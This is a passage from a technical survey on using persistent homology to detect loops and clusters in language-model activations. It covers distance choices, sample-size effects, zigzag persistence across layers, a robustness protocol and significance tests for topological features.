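For example, suppose 1,000 points lie evenly around a ring, each linked to the seven nearest points on either side. Opposite points are 72 steps apart. A stray edge joining two opposite points reduces the shortest path between them to a single step, but lowers the uncorrected resistance only from about 1.9 to 0.7 ohms, because current already flows along many parallel routes.

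Diffusion distance is also based on random walks. The distance between two points is how much the distributions of walkers' end positions differ after t steps from each point. Walkers rarely cross a stray edge, so it has little effect on the distance. Damrich and colleagues proved that the corrected effective resistance is a sum of squared diffusion distances over all walk lengths except the shortest, so the analyst doesn't have to choose t.

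To compare the Euclidean distance with twelve alternatives, they drew 1,000 points from each of five shapes (a circle, two linked circles, the pinched circle, a sphere and a torus), placed them in up to 50 dimensions and added noise. For a shape with m true holes, the detection score is the difference in length between the m-th and (m+1)-th longest bars, divided by the length of the m-th. A score near 1 means the true holes stand out clearly. The score is 0 if every bar's death is less than 1.25 times its birth.

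| Distance | Result on the noisy circle in 50 dimensions |
|---|---|
| Euclidean | Score falls to 0 at a noise level of about 0.2 |
| Fermat | No improvement |
| Distance-to-measure | Score collapses at about 0.15 |
| Shortest path, core distance, neighbour weights from t-SNE or UMAP | Modest improvement |
| Distance in a two-dimensional t-SNE or UMAP plot | Very good |
| Effective resistance, diffusion distance, Laplacian Eigenmaps | Excellent |

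The core distance raises every distance from a point to at least the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. UMAP and t-SNE draw high-dimensional data in a plane, and Laplacian Eigenmaps computes coordinates from the neighbour graph.

The Fermat distance handled outliers well in the previous section but fails here, which shows that robustness to a few bad points doesn't guarantee robustness to a little noise in every point. It favours paths made of many short hops, but this cloud has no short hops. Opposite points on the circle are about 3.2 apart, so with a power of 3 the direct jump has a Fermat length of about 33. A detour through a point halfway round takes two hops of about 2.9 and has a Fermat length of about 47. The direct jump is therefore the shortest path, and the Fermat distance ranks pairs just as the Euclidean distance does.

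The graph-based spectral distances (effective resistance, diffusion distance and Laplacian Eigenmaps) also did best on most of the other shapes. On the torus, however, effective resistance only matched the Euclidean distance and diffusion distance did poorly, although both improved with a denser sample. No method found a persistent loop on the sphere, which has none. In tests with up to 5,000 dimensions, the spectral distances worked in more than ten times as many dimensions as the Euclidean distance did, but they eventually failed too.

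Damrich and colleagues tested the distances on six real datasets of gene activity in single cells, with 10 to 5,156 dimensions and known cycles such as cell division. The spectral distances scored highest. Effective resistance and diffusion distance both found the two known cycles in the malaria parasite data, with scores above 0.9. For several distances, though, the most persistent loop in at least one dataset was probably not the biological one, which the researchers discovered only by checking which cells the loop passed through.

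The benchmark reports each method's results at its best setting, which was chosen using the known correct answer. The researchers found that the spectral distances were not very sensitive to the settings, but they have no proof that these distances overcome high-dimensional noise. They suggest applying the distances to neural network activations but did not test this.

Activations could pose a problem that the benchmark does not cover. Suppose a researcher has 20 activations for each day of the week, in seven tight clumps, and links each point to its 15 nearest neighbours. All the links stay within a clump, so the graph splits into seven separate pieces and the effective resistance between them is infinite. Raising the number of neighbours above 19 forces links between clumps, which can connect the graph even if no activation lies between two days.

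### When more dimensions help

Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *How high is 'high'?*. In their model, persistence diagrams reveal the hidden shape more clearly as the dimension grows, and this does not require more dimensions than points.

Each data point in the model has a position z on a hidden shape, such as a circle. Each of the p coordinates is a separate random function of z, plus noise. No single coordinate reveals much about z, but each gives an independent view of it, and the distance between two points adds up all these views. The quantity that matters is the ambient intrinsic dimension:

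p_int = total variance over all directions ÷ variance in the most variable direction

The value of p_int is at most p, which it reaches when all directions vary equally, and it falls towards 1 when a single direction dominates. Sansford and colleagues proved that the distances between n points reflect the hidden shape when p_int is much larger than the logarithm of n. This is a mild condition, since the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9 and that of a million is 13.8. In their example of a distorted circle with 1,000 points and little noise, the ring was unrecognisable with 3 coordinates and clear with 20.

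The result does not contradict the theorems of Hiraoka and colleagues, because the signal behaves differently in the two models. Take the unit circle in 50 dimensions with noise of 0.25, and suppose that each added coordinate carries as much signal as the first 50 do on average. The radius then grows with the square root of the dimension and reaches 10 in 5,000 dimensions. Neighbours are still about 25 apart, but the loop now dies at about √(300 + 625), or 30.4. The gap between these distances is 5.4, compared with 0.06 when the radius stays at 1, and the distances still scatter by 0.25.

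The signal does not have to occupy many dimensions. In the toy circle, the noise-free points always lie in a three-dimensional subspace, so a suitable rotation would put the whole signal into three coordinates without changing the barcode. Each additional coordinate strengthens the signal by making the circle larger within its subspace, whereas under the assumptions of Hiraoka and colleagues each one adds only noise.

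Even in the favourable case, the error bound that Sansford and colleagues derive contains a noise-variance term that never vanishes. In the example, the loop's bar, measured relative to the radius, is less than a third of its noise-free length, however many dimensions there are. Its ratio of death to birth stays at 1.22, below the benchmark's cut-off of 1.25, so the loop would score 0 even though it stands out from the scatter by a factor of more than 20. The model also assumes that the random functions are independent across coordinates and rarely take extreme values. With heavier tails, p_int has to be larger.

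### What plays the part of noise in a language model

A language model's activations have no measurement noise, because the same prompt gives the same vector every time, apart from rounding. But the activation at the word "Tuesday" also depends on the rest of the sentence and on everything else the model represents there. A researcher looking for the shape that the weekday activations form has to treat this variation as noise.

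Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes the activation as φ(z) + η, where φ(z) depends on the concept of interest and η depends on all other features of the input. If the two parts are independent, the expected squared distance between two activations rises by twice the total variance of η. This term replaces 2σ²d, so the formula no longer contains the ambient dimension d.

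The number of directions in which η varies still matters, because it determines how much the noise scatters the distances. In the 50-dimensional example, the noise has a total variance of 3.125 and raises squared distances by 6.25. If the same total variance were spread evenly over 1,000 directions, the squared distances between neighbours would vary by only about 0.28, and the loop would stand out clearly. Over 5 directions they would vary by about 4, more than the difference of 3 between the squared scales at which the loop is born and dies. A fixed amount of contextual variation therefore obscures the loop less when it occupies many directions. When it occupies few, the distances do not become nearly equal, but the barcode mostly describes the shape of the contexts.

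This could easily happen with weekdays. If 20 sentence templates differ from one another more than the days do, the activations form 20 clusters, one per template, and H0 detects those clusters. Averaging over templates solves the problem if each activation is close to the sum of a day contribution and a template contribution. The templates then shift the averages for all seven days equally, which doesn't change the distances between them, but the averages don't show the spread of individual activations.

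Recent measurements suggest that activations vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates:

- *Local dimension.* *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports intrinsic dimensions that peak at about 19 to 22 in six models with 768 to 2,048 coordinates. The estimate compares each point's distances to its first and second nearest neighbours. Independent noise of any size in every coordinate should push it much higher, although such estimates tend to be too low when the true dimension is high.
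- *Overall spread.* *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the directions with more than negligible variation across 200 prompts. It finds 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in a Llama model and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in a Qwen model. With 200 prompts the count could not exceed 199, so more varied inputs might reveal more directions.
- *Change with depth.* *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) finds that the local dimension falls with depth in five of seven models while the overall spread grows.

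If contextual variation is roughly Gaussian and fills about 60 directions evenly, squared distances between activations that share the same concept vary by about 18% around their average. Independent noise in all 4,096 coordinates would make them vary by about 2%. If the contextual variation is spread unevenly across its directions, the distances vary even more. So real activations are probably not close to the limit in which all points are equally distant, and contextual variation that has a shape of its own is the more likely problem.

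These counts do not show whether the condition of Sansford and colleagues holds. Their p_int describes how much the coordinates could vary at one fixed position on the hidden shape across draws of the random functions. A researcher with one trained network can measure only how its activations vary across inputs. These two kinds of variation can differ greatly. In the toy circle with 20 coordinates, p_int is 20, but the noise-free points span only three directions.

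Euclidean distance also gives weight to variation that the model hardly uses. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured how a small change at the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B affects the last layer, and found that only about seven of 4,096 directions have a substantial effect. A long bar could therefore come from activation differences that barely influence the output.

Some researchers try to isolate a concept before they study its shape. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They kept only the part of GPT-2 small's activations that represents years of the twentieth century. The years then lay along a curve in nearly chronological order, with a rank correlation above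 0.99 between the year and its position.

Modell instead collected the activations of Llama 2-7b for 29,503 songs, films and books with known release dates. He trained a probe on half of them to find functions of the date that a linear readout of the activations can predict, and kept the other half for testing. When he moved activations along the resulting curve, the model's answers about release years changed accordingly, which is evidence that the model uses the curve.

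This kind of isolation removes much of the unwanted variation, but it can also predetermine the result. The probe fits smooth functions of the date, so the fitted curve is always connected, and its persistent homology would show one connected component even if the activations formed separate clusters by decade. To find out whether there are gaps, a researcher has to project held-out activations and compute the barcode of those points, which still contain any contextual variation the probe failed to remove.

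## Sample size, distance and other settings

Whether a sample is large enough to reveal a gap or a loop depends mainly on the distance between neighbouring activations. A hole narrower than this distance does not appear in the barcode. When the cloud of activations has a high intrinsic dimension (the number of coordinates needed locally to describe where the points lie), the distance shrinks very slowly as the sample grows.

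### How fast the spacing shrinks

If n points fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, neighbours are roughly n^(−1/d) apart, because each point's share of the volume is 1/n. For example, 4,096 points in a square form a 64-by-64 grid with a spacing of about 0.016. In 12 dimensions, the same number of points gives only two per axis, so the spacing is about 0.5. Halving the spacing takes 2^d times as many points, which is about 6 times as many in 2.5 dimensions and 16,384 times as many in 14.

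Language models cover this whole range. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of Llama-3-8B's activations at the last token of 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The estimate was 2.5 after the first attention block, peaked at 14 around layer 16, and fell sharply over the next three layers. The peak was 16.5 when the prompt included five solved examples, and 21 after fine-tuning on the task. The formula then gives these spacings, as fractions of the cloud's width:

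| Place in Llama-3-8B | Dimension | 160 points | 4,096 points | 1 million points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first attention block | 2.5 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Peak, question only | 14 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Peak, five solved examples | 16.5 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Peak, after fine-tuning | 21 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

If the cloud has a loop whose radius is a quarter of the cloud's width, the loop fills in at a scale of about 0.43 times that width. With 4,096 points, the loop is easy to see at dimension 2.5, but at dimension 14 it would fill in before neighbouring points connect. Even with a million points, its bar at dimension 14 would be very short.

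Researchers can get around this by choosing inputs that vary less. If they change only the year in a fixed sentence, the activations lie close to a curve and a hundred of them are plenty, but the result holds only for that sentence.

Newer estimates of intrinsic dimension are similar. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values mostly between 5 and 38 in models with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found the mid-layer peak again on five non-overlapping samples of 10,000 text sequences each. However, Doimo and colleagues found no such peak in Llama-2-7B.

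*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) argues that estimates of intrinsic dimension do not track the true dimension. Almost all standard layers stretch distances by at most a constant factor, and the paper proves that such a map cannot raise the intrinsic dimension. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers of nearly every model. The paper also notes that a language model's inputs are sequences from a finite vocabulary, so its activations form a countable set, whose exact dimension is zero. The estimates rise because the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, and the estimators give a higher dimension when these distances are relatively similar. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* found that two common estimators agree at almost every layer, but both use ratios of neighbour distances,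 so they share this problem.

For planning a sample, though, the useful quantity is the ratio Doimo and colleagues measured between each point's distance to its 32nd nearest neighbour and its distance to its 16th. A dimension of 14 means that the 32nd is about 5% farther away, and a dimension of 2.5 means about 32%. Discarding half the prompts at random makes the old 32nd neighbour roughly the new 16th, so it widens the spacing by those same percentages, whatever the true dimension is. Extrapolating to much larger samples is less safe. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimators come out far too low when the true dimension is high, so the lower rows of the table may be optimistic.

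### What the convergence theorems promise

Chazal, Glisse and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates of convergence for persistence diagrams in Topological Data Analysis*, proved how quickly a sample's persistence diagram approaches the diagram of the shape it came from. They assume that a ball of radius r around any point of the shape contains at least a fraction a·r^b of the data, where b plays the role of the intrinsic dimension. For n independent points, the expected bottleneck distance between the two diagrams is then at most

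C × (ln n / n)^(1/b)

where C depends only on a and b. The logarithm is there because the bound has to cover the emptiest region of the shape as well as the typical one. With 4,096 points and b = 14, it raises the 0.55 in the table to 0.64. They also proved that no other way of estimating the diagram can do better in general, apart from the logarithm. A cleverer algorithm therefore cannot replace missing data unless the researcher makes further assumptions about the shape.

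The theorem requires independent points, and prompts built from 20 templates are not independent draws from the text a model sees. The theorem also describes every place activations can land, however rarely. Suppose one weekday sentence in a million puts the activation halfway between Monday and Tuesday, and the same is true for every other pair of neighboring days. In the limit of infinite samples, the diagram shows a connected ring, but a sample of a few thousand sentences almost always shows seven clusters. Both results are correct, and which one applies depends on whether a claim about continuity is meant to include very rare inputs.

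### Subsampling, and what repeated subsamples can show

To save computation, researchers often compute barcodes for many small subsamples and combine them. Chazal, Fasy and colleagues (2014), in *Subsampling Methods for Persistent Homology*, turn each subsample's diagram into a persistence landscape, the stack of tent-shaped functions described earlier, and average the landscapes. The random error in this average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of subsamples. Taking more subsamples does not reduce the bias, which depends on the size m of each subsample and has a bound of order (ln m / m)^(1/b).

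They suggest taking about (m / ln m)^(2/b) subsamples, where the two parts are of similar size. For m = 160, ignoring constants, that is about 16 subsamples at dimension 2.5 and two at dimension 14. Taking more subsamples gives a more precise estimate, but only of the average landscape for samples of 160 points. *Stochastic Convergence of Persistence Landscapes and Silhouettes* (2013) gives confidence bands for this average but leaves open how far it lies from the landscape of the full data. *Approximating Persistent Homology for Large Datasets* (2022) notes that an average landscape may not correspond to any single persistence diagram, so a researcher cannot always read individual bars from it.

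Averaging over subsamples reduces the effect of outliers, provided the subsamples are small compared with the data. Suppose a circle of 10,000 points has one stray point at its centre. Only 1.6% of subsamples of 160 points include the stray point, so the average barely changes. If the whole dataset has 250 points, 64% of the subsamples include it, and averaging gives little protection.

The same proportions affect how much evidence the subsamples provide. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* uses 64 subsamples of 160 points from each cloud of 250, so any two share about 102 points. The paper reports that treating the 64 as independent observations produced highly inflated significance levels, so it averages them into one set of numbers for each combination of model, training objective, prompt type, layer and checkpoint. For a plain average of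 250 numbers, treating 64 such subsamples as independent would give a standard error about eleven times too small. Independent evidence requires new prompts, or new training runs if the claim is about training.

In his master's thesis, *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures*, Świder (2024) tested the effect of sample size in image classifiers. He took between 50 and 500 images from each class of CIFAR-100 and compared each subset's diagram with the one for all 500. In late layers, the number of loops and voids grew strongly with the number of images. The bottleneck distance to the full diagram levelled off at about 250 images in later layers, and for some classes and layers it rose as he added more. It reached zero only when he used all 500 images. These results are consistent with very slow convergence, and Świder concluded that researchers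 should compare only clouds of equal size. Removing outliers made almost no difference in convolutional networks. In a vision transformer, the outlier filter removed about 10 of the 500 points per class in the first blocks and more than 50 for some classes in block 11.

Even when every subsample has one long H1 bar, the bars may not describe the same loop. Carlsson and de Silva (2008) point out in *Zigzag Persistence* that if subsamples have n features on average, the data could have n features that every subsample detects, or ten times as many that each appear in one subsample out of ten. To tell these cases apart, they build the complex on the union of two subsamples and count a loop from each as the same feature if the two become the same loop in the union. *Applications of Zigzag Persistence to Topological Data Analysis* (2011) turned this into working algorithms.

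Reani and Bobrowski (2021), in *Cycle Registration in Persistent Homology with Applications in Topological Bootstrap*, point out that the chain breaks if a single subsample misses the loop. They match the loops of each resample directly with those of the original data and count how often each one reappears. One of their examples has a small, dense circle and three isolated points far apart. As balls grow around the points, the loop through the three isolated points lasts longer than the circle's loop. A bootstrap resample, which draws as many points as the original with replacement, omits any given point about 37% of the time, so all three isolated points appear in only about a quarter of resamples, while the circle reappears in nearly all of them.

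### Distance, centring and scaling

If all activations have the same length L, cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two activations) equals the squared Euclidean distance divided by 2L². Edges enter the Rips filtration in the same order under both distances, so the features are the same, but cosine distance squares each feature's ratio of death to birth. A loop with a ratio of 1.22 under Euclidean distance falls below the 1.25 cut-off in the benchmark of Damrich and colleagues, but its ratio under cosine distance is 1.49, which passes. The same threshold is therefore stricter for Euclidean distance than for cosine distance.

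When activations differ in length, the order of the edges changes too. Schulte and Rügamer measured last-token activations for 10,000 text prompts in three language models. The activations' lengths and the distances between neighbours grew with depth, while the average cosine similarity stayed roughly flat. Euclidean bars can therefore get longer from layer to layer even if the activations' directions keep the same arrangement. Świder avoided this by rescaling each activation to zero mean and unit variance, which gives them all the same length.

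Centring, which subtracts the average activation, does not change Euclidean distances but can change cosine distances a lot. Suppose a ring of radius 1 lies in a plane through the origin, with its centre 10 away from the origin. Seen from the origin, the ring spans about 11 degrees, and its near and far sides lie in the same directions, so the loop disappears under cosine distance unless the activations are centred first. This probably matters in Pythia-6.9B, where Schulte and Rügamer found an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, because activations with such similar directions lie far from the origin as a group.

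Centring can also create a loop. If a researcher projects a round, structureless blob onto two principal components, which centres it, and then uses cosine distance, the distance between two points depends only on their directions from the centre. This is equivalent to placing the points on a circle, so the barcode has one long H1 bar.

Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance can hide a real loop. Suppose a ring of radius 1 occupies two coordinates, and 50 others contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The loop appears at a distance of about 1 and lasts until about 2. Rescaling enlarges the ring's radius only to 1.41 but makes the noise ten times larger, so the loop lasts only from about 10 to 10.3 and is lost among the accidental loops. Language models also normalise activations. Schulte and Rügamer left the last layer out of most of their plots because a final normalisation step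 changes it drastically.

### Projection, neighbours and token position

PCA can discard the structure of interest. If a ring of radius 1 has a variance of 0.5 in each of its two directions, and the surrounding sentences add two directions with a variance of 4 each, the top two components capture only the sentence variation. Keeping four components includes the ring, but also adds a large amount of sentence variation to the distances between points.

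Projection can also close an open curve. Suppose a model places a sequence of dates along one turn of a helix with radius 1 and height 2. The two ends are 2 apart, and the barcode has at most a short H1 bar. Removing the vertical direction turns the curve into a full circle, whose H1 bar runs from near 0 to 1.73. PCA would keep most of the vertical direction here because it varies a lot, but a hand-picked pair of components or a trained probe might not.

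Methods that link each point to its k nearest neighbours, including the spectral distances of the previous section, depend on k, and the best k depends on the sample size. In 2020, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim studied toy datasets with known holes, chose k and a distance scale that recovered those holes in the input, and kept these values for the deeper layers. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with fewer points and had to use different values. The holes in a language model's activations are not known in advance, so k and the scale can't be calibrated this way.

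Token position changes which representation the researcher studies. Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, gave Mistral 7B twelve prompts that asked which month comes four months after a given one. At the token that names the month, a loop lasted from layer 5 to layer 14. At the last token of the prompt, a loop lasted from layer 21 to layer 32. Whether the loop seems to form early or late could therefore depend on the position studied. Pooling several positions can also hide structure. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics*, the differences between training objectives were much weaker when the point clouds included the last 16 tokens of each prompt instead of only the final one.

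### Coefficients, homology degree and summaries

Homology calculations use coefficients from a chosen field, usually the field with two elements, 0 and 1. The choice makes no difference to H0 or to a plain ring, but it matters for twisted surfaces such as the Klein bottle. Over the field with two elements, a Klein bottle has Betti numbers 1, 2, 1, the same as a torus, so a researcher who uses only that field can't tell the two apart. Over the field with three elements, a Klein bottle has Betti numbers 1, 1, 0, the same as a circle.

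The highest homology degree computed also limits what a study can conclude. A torus and a figure eight both have one piece and two loops, so computing only H0 and H1 cannot distinguish them. Adding H2 distinguishes these two, but some spaces have the same Betti numbers in every degree. Reani and Bobrowski sampled two such spaces, a torus and a sphere with two circles attached, and obtained similar persistence diagrams.

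Most studies then reduce the bars to a few numbers, many of which depend on sample size. *Tracking Representation Dynamics* uses 41, of which 19 describe H0, 21 describe H1, and one is the ratio of loops to pieces. One of the 41, persistence entropy, is −Σ p ln p, where p is each bar's share of the total length. Its maximum, reached when all bars are equally long, is the logarithm of the number of bars. A subsample of 160 points has 159 finite H0 bars, so its H0 entropy cannot exceed ln 159, or 5.07. A structureless Gaussian cloud of the same size and dimension scored about 5.07, and the activations after fine-tuning scored close to that. With 500 points the maximum would be 6.21, so the same representation could score higher just because more points were sampled.

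### Zigzag persistence across layers

Ordinary persistence requires each complex to contain the previous one. This fails across the layers of a network, because two prompts that are neighbours in layer 10 may be far apart in layer 11. Zigzag persistence allows inclusions in either direction. Between the complexes of consecutive layers, Gardinazzi and colleagues insert their intersection, made up of the edges and triangles present in both, which each complex contains. A 1972 theorem by Gabriel guarantees that the whole sequence breaks down into a unique set of bars. Each bar covers a range of layers, so a long bar means that a loop persists through many layers, but gives no information about the loop's size.

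The complex at each layer links every prompt to its k nearest neighbours and includes every triangle and higher simplex whose edges are all present. The choice of k affects how long loops appear to last. Suppose twelve months form a bare ring in layer 10, and in layer 11 March is linked to May instead of April. The intersection of the two layers' complexes is missing one edge of the ring, so the loop's bar ends and a new one begins in layer 11, even if the ring looks almost the same. With a larger k, the intersection may contain another route around the ring, in which case the bar continues.

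The main experiments used four 32-layer models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B) and the last token of each prompt, with 16 separate subsets of 500 prompts. The researchers tested k from 1 to 15 and chose 4 because it produced the most holes. From about k = 6 the whole graph is connected, so H0 contains no information.

| What they varied | What stayed the same | What changed |
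|---|---|---|
| Model, up to 70 billion parameters | Long-lived loops are most common in the middle layers | Height of the peak, highest in Pythia and lowest in Mistral among the four main models |
| Dataset (film reviews, web text, mathematics, code) | Overall shape of the curves | Fewer short-lived loops in the middle layers for most programming languages |
| Subset size, 100 to 1,000 prompts | Averages agree within one standard deviation | More variation between small subsets |
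| Removing edges by length | Shape of the curve for loops | H0 becomes informative |

In all four main models, many short-lived loops form in the early layers, the longest-lasting ones form around the middle, and a burst of new loops appears in the last two or three layers. Gardinazzi and colleagues call the results qualitatively similar and quantitatively different. They judged similarity from the shape of the curves, without a numerical standard. The curves summarise very large numbers of loops, so stable curves do not show that any individual loop is stable. Choosing k to maximise the number of holes is reasonable for collecting statistics, but it would be a poor choice for testing whether a hole exists.

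They also used the curves to decide which layers to delete from a model. In Llama 3, this zigzag method selected the same nine layers as two existing methods based on the similarity of adjacent layers. In Mistral, it selected layers 20 to 29 and the other methods selected 19 to 28. Accuracy on MMLU was 53% with the zigzag method and 38% with the others. In Llama 2, the selections differed by a similar shift of one layer, but the zigzag method had lower accuracy, at 37% against 44%.

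### A robustness protocol

A researcher claiming that weekday activations form a continuous ring should first write down which bars the claim predicts. As the sample from a continuous ring grows, all the finite H0 bars get shorter and the loop is born at a smaller scale. If the activations instead form seven clusters equally spaced around a circle, six H0 bars stay near 0.87 times the circle's radius however many prompts the researcher adds, and the loop is still born at about that scale. The layer and token position are part of the claim, so the researcher should fix them in advance and report results for any others separately.

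| Setting | Values to compare | Agreement that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Ten samples with no shared prompts and different sentence templates | The loop appears in at least nine and passes through the days in the same order |
| Sample size | The full sample, a half and a quarter | The loop's death changes by less than about 10%, and its birth behaves as one of the two claims predicts |
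| Distance | Euclidean, Euclidean after centring and rescaling to equal length, and one neighbour-graph distance | The same loop has the largest ratio of death to birth each time |
| Projection | None, and PCA to one, two and four times the estimated intrinsic dimension | The loop appears in at least three of the four |
| Number of neighbours, if used | k, 2k and 4k | The loop appears at all three |
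| Coefficient field | Two and three elements | The long bars are the same |

The cut-offs are conventions, and choosing them before seeing the barcodes matters more than their values. Bar lengths are not comparable across distances, so the test is whether the same loop appears under each distance. The researcher can check this with the matching method of Reani and Bobrowski or, when the inputs have labels, by listing the labels around the loop. Carlsson and de Silva propose zigzag persistence for settings such as the amount of smoothing in a density estimate. A long bar in the zigzag barcode shows that one feature survives over a range of values.

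Three sample sizes, three distances and four projections give 36 combinations for each set of prompts. The researcher should report all of them, because the best of 36 barcodes can look convincing by chance. If the loop appears only after centring and rescaling, the narrower claim that the directions of the activations form a ring may still hold. If it appears only at one value of k or one number of components, it is more likely to come from that setting than from the activations.

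## Testing whether a feature is more than chance

A feature is significant if it would rarely appear in data without the claimed structure. This is a separate requirement from stability, which means that small changes in the data produce only small changes in the persistence diagram. Even a loop that survives changes of distance and projection may be of a kind that occurs in structureless data.

A bar can be stable without being significant. Suppose a thousand points lie at random in a large square, with neighbours about 10 apart, and an accidental loop lasts from 12 to 18. Its persistence is 6, so the loop survives if every point moves by less than 1.5. Multiplying all coordinates by 100 lets it survive movements of less than 150, but adds no evidence that the loop is more than chance.

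A bar can also be significant without being stable. If 100 points lie evenly around a circle of radius 0.01, their loop lasts from about 0.0006 to 0.0175. Its death scale is 28 times its birth scale, a ratio that random points would almost never produce. But the stability theorem no longer guarantees that the loop survives once points move by more than 0.004, so a little noise could erase it.

### A band around the diagonal

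Fasy, Lecci and colleagues (2014), in *Confidence Sets for Persistence Diagrams*, turned the stability theorem into a test. They assume that the points come from an unknown shape M, and they treat the diagram of the sample as an estimate of the diagram of M. The bottleneck distance between the two diagrams is at most the Hausdorff distance between the sample and M. So they look for a number c that exceeds this Hausdorff distance in at least 95% of samples. An error of size c could create any bar with persistence up to 2c, and these bars count as noise. On the diagram they fill a band of width √2·c along the diagonal. (The scale here is the radius of a ball around each point. With pairwise distances, as in the Rips filtration, the threshold is 4c.)

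Nobody can observe M, so the analyst has to estimate c. One method draws many subsamples, computes the Hausdorff distance from each to the full sample, and sets c to twice the value that only 5% of those distances exceed. This works because a subsample leaves wider gaps than the full sample does, but it makes the estimate cautious. For 10,000 random points on a unit circle and subsamples of 500, c is about 0.11, although the sample typically lies within 0.003 of the circle in Hausdorff distance. The loop's persistence is almost 1, still well above the threshold of 0.23.

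Another method computes c from the lowest density of points anywhere on M, and it missed the loop when Fasy and colleagues sampled part of a circle thinly. Subsampling found that loop. When they added a few outliers to a circle, neither method found the loop significant. The outliers barely changed the results of a version that tracks the level sets of an estimated density, but that version also missed the loop on the thinly sampled circle.

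Because c limits the movement of all the bars at once, the band's 95% confidence level applies to the whole diagram, and the analyst does not need to correct for the number of bars.

Activations fit the confidence band's assumptions poorly. The proofs require independent points on a smooth closed shape without edges, with a density that never falls to zero, although Fasy and colleagues think weaker conditions would be enough. The band also becomes very wide in high dimensions, because c, which sets its width, is at least as large as the typical spacing between points. With 4,096 points at an intrinsic dimension of 14, a loop whose radius is a quarter of the cloud's width would always fall inside the band.

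A bar in the diagram of M does not always correspond to a hole in M. If M is a thick letter C, it has no hole, but balls growing around its points close the gap in the C before they fill the middle. The diagram of M therefore contains a real H1 bar, and with enough data that bar will be significant according to the band.

### A universal null distribution

*On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams* (Bobrowski and Skraba, 2022) proposes a test that can dismiss the loop in a C-shaped point cloud as chance. The test compares each bar with the accidental bars in the same diagram. It measures a bar by π, the ratio of death to birth, because rescaling the data does not change this ratio and because a few scattered outliers form loops that are large but born late, which keeps their ratio small. The test covers only loops and voids, because H0 bars are born at 0 and their ratio is undefined.

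Each ratio then goes through a transformation:

ℓ = A × ln(ln π) + B

A is 1 for the Rips filtration and 1/2 for the Čech filtration. B is a shift, computed from the diagram itself, that makes the average of all the ℓ values equal to −0.577. Bobrowski and Skraba found that the transformed values of accidental bars follow the same curve almost regardless of where the points came from. The curve matches a left-skewed Gumbel distribution, under which the chance of a value of at least ℓ is

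p = exp(−e^ℓ)

For the Rips filtration this simplifies to p = π^(−0.56/G), where G is the geometric mean of ln π over all the bars in the diagram.

Suppose a Rips barcode of weekday activations has 200 H1 bars and G = 0.08, which means that a typical accidental loop dies at a scale about 8% larger than its birth. A loop through seven tight clumps, evenly spaced on a unit circle, has a death-to-birth ratio of 2.25. The logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81, so the exponent is 0.81 × 0.56 / 0.08 = 5.7, and p = e^(−5.7) = 0.0034. But among 200 bars, some accidental loop will often have a ratio this large. The Bonferroni correction therefore multiplies each p-value by the number of bars.

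| Loop | Birth | Death | Ratio | p | p × 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop among scattered points | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.037 | above 1 |
| Seven clumps on a unit circle | 0.87 | 1.95 | 2.25 | 0.0034 | 0.68 |
| Ring of radius 1 with a widest gap of 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.73 | 3.46 | 0.00016 | 0.03 |

Only the ring passes at the 5% level, which requires a ratio above 3.26. More prompts would widen the difference, because the ratio grows for a continuous ring but stays at 2.25 for the clumps. With 2,000 bars in the diagram and the same G, the cut-off would rise to 4.5.

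Although the seven clumps fail this test, their arrangement may not be accidental. The test in effect treats each clump as a single point, and seven points can easily surround an empty region by chance.

B is computed from the data, so the cut-off adapts to noise, whereas the benchmark by Damrich and colleagues uses a fixed ratio of 1.25. With 200 bars, the cut-off would be 1.16 if G were 0.01 and 1.56 if G were 0.03.

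The test also helps when the full filtration takes too much computation. If a loop is born at scale 0.50 and is still alive when the researcher stops the computation at 1.63, its death-to-birth ratio is at least 3.26, which is already significant. However, stopping early can leave out accidental bars, which changes both B and the correction.

Bobrowski and Skraba tried the test on 1,000 points from a ring-shaped region with an outer radius of 1. In the two samples they show, the loop was significant when the inner radius was 0.4 but not when it was 0.2. When they cut a strip out of the ring to make a C, the test often reported a loop if the strip was very narrow, but it rejected the false loop every time at a width of about 0.15.

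### What is proved and what rests on simulation

Most of the evidence for the universal curve is experimental. Bobrowski and Skraba tested it on clouds of 10,000 to a million points, sampled from boxes, spheres, tori and Klein bottles, and from distributions so heavy-tailed that they have no average. The curve also fitted dependent data, including the path of a Brownian motion, patches of natural images and a speech recording. It failed for points on a slightly disturbed grid and for a process whose points repel each other, because evenly spaced points cannot form dense clusters. The peer-reviewed version, *A universal null-distribution for topological data analysis* (Bobrowski and Skraba, 2023), also presents the curve as an experimental finding.

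Mathematicians have proved weaker statements:

- *Raw diagrams.* *Limit theorems for persistence diagrams* (2016) proves that the diagrams of many random point processes settle down to a limit. This limit depends on the process, and on whether its points attract or repel each other.
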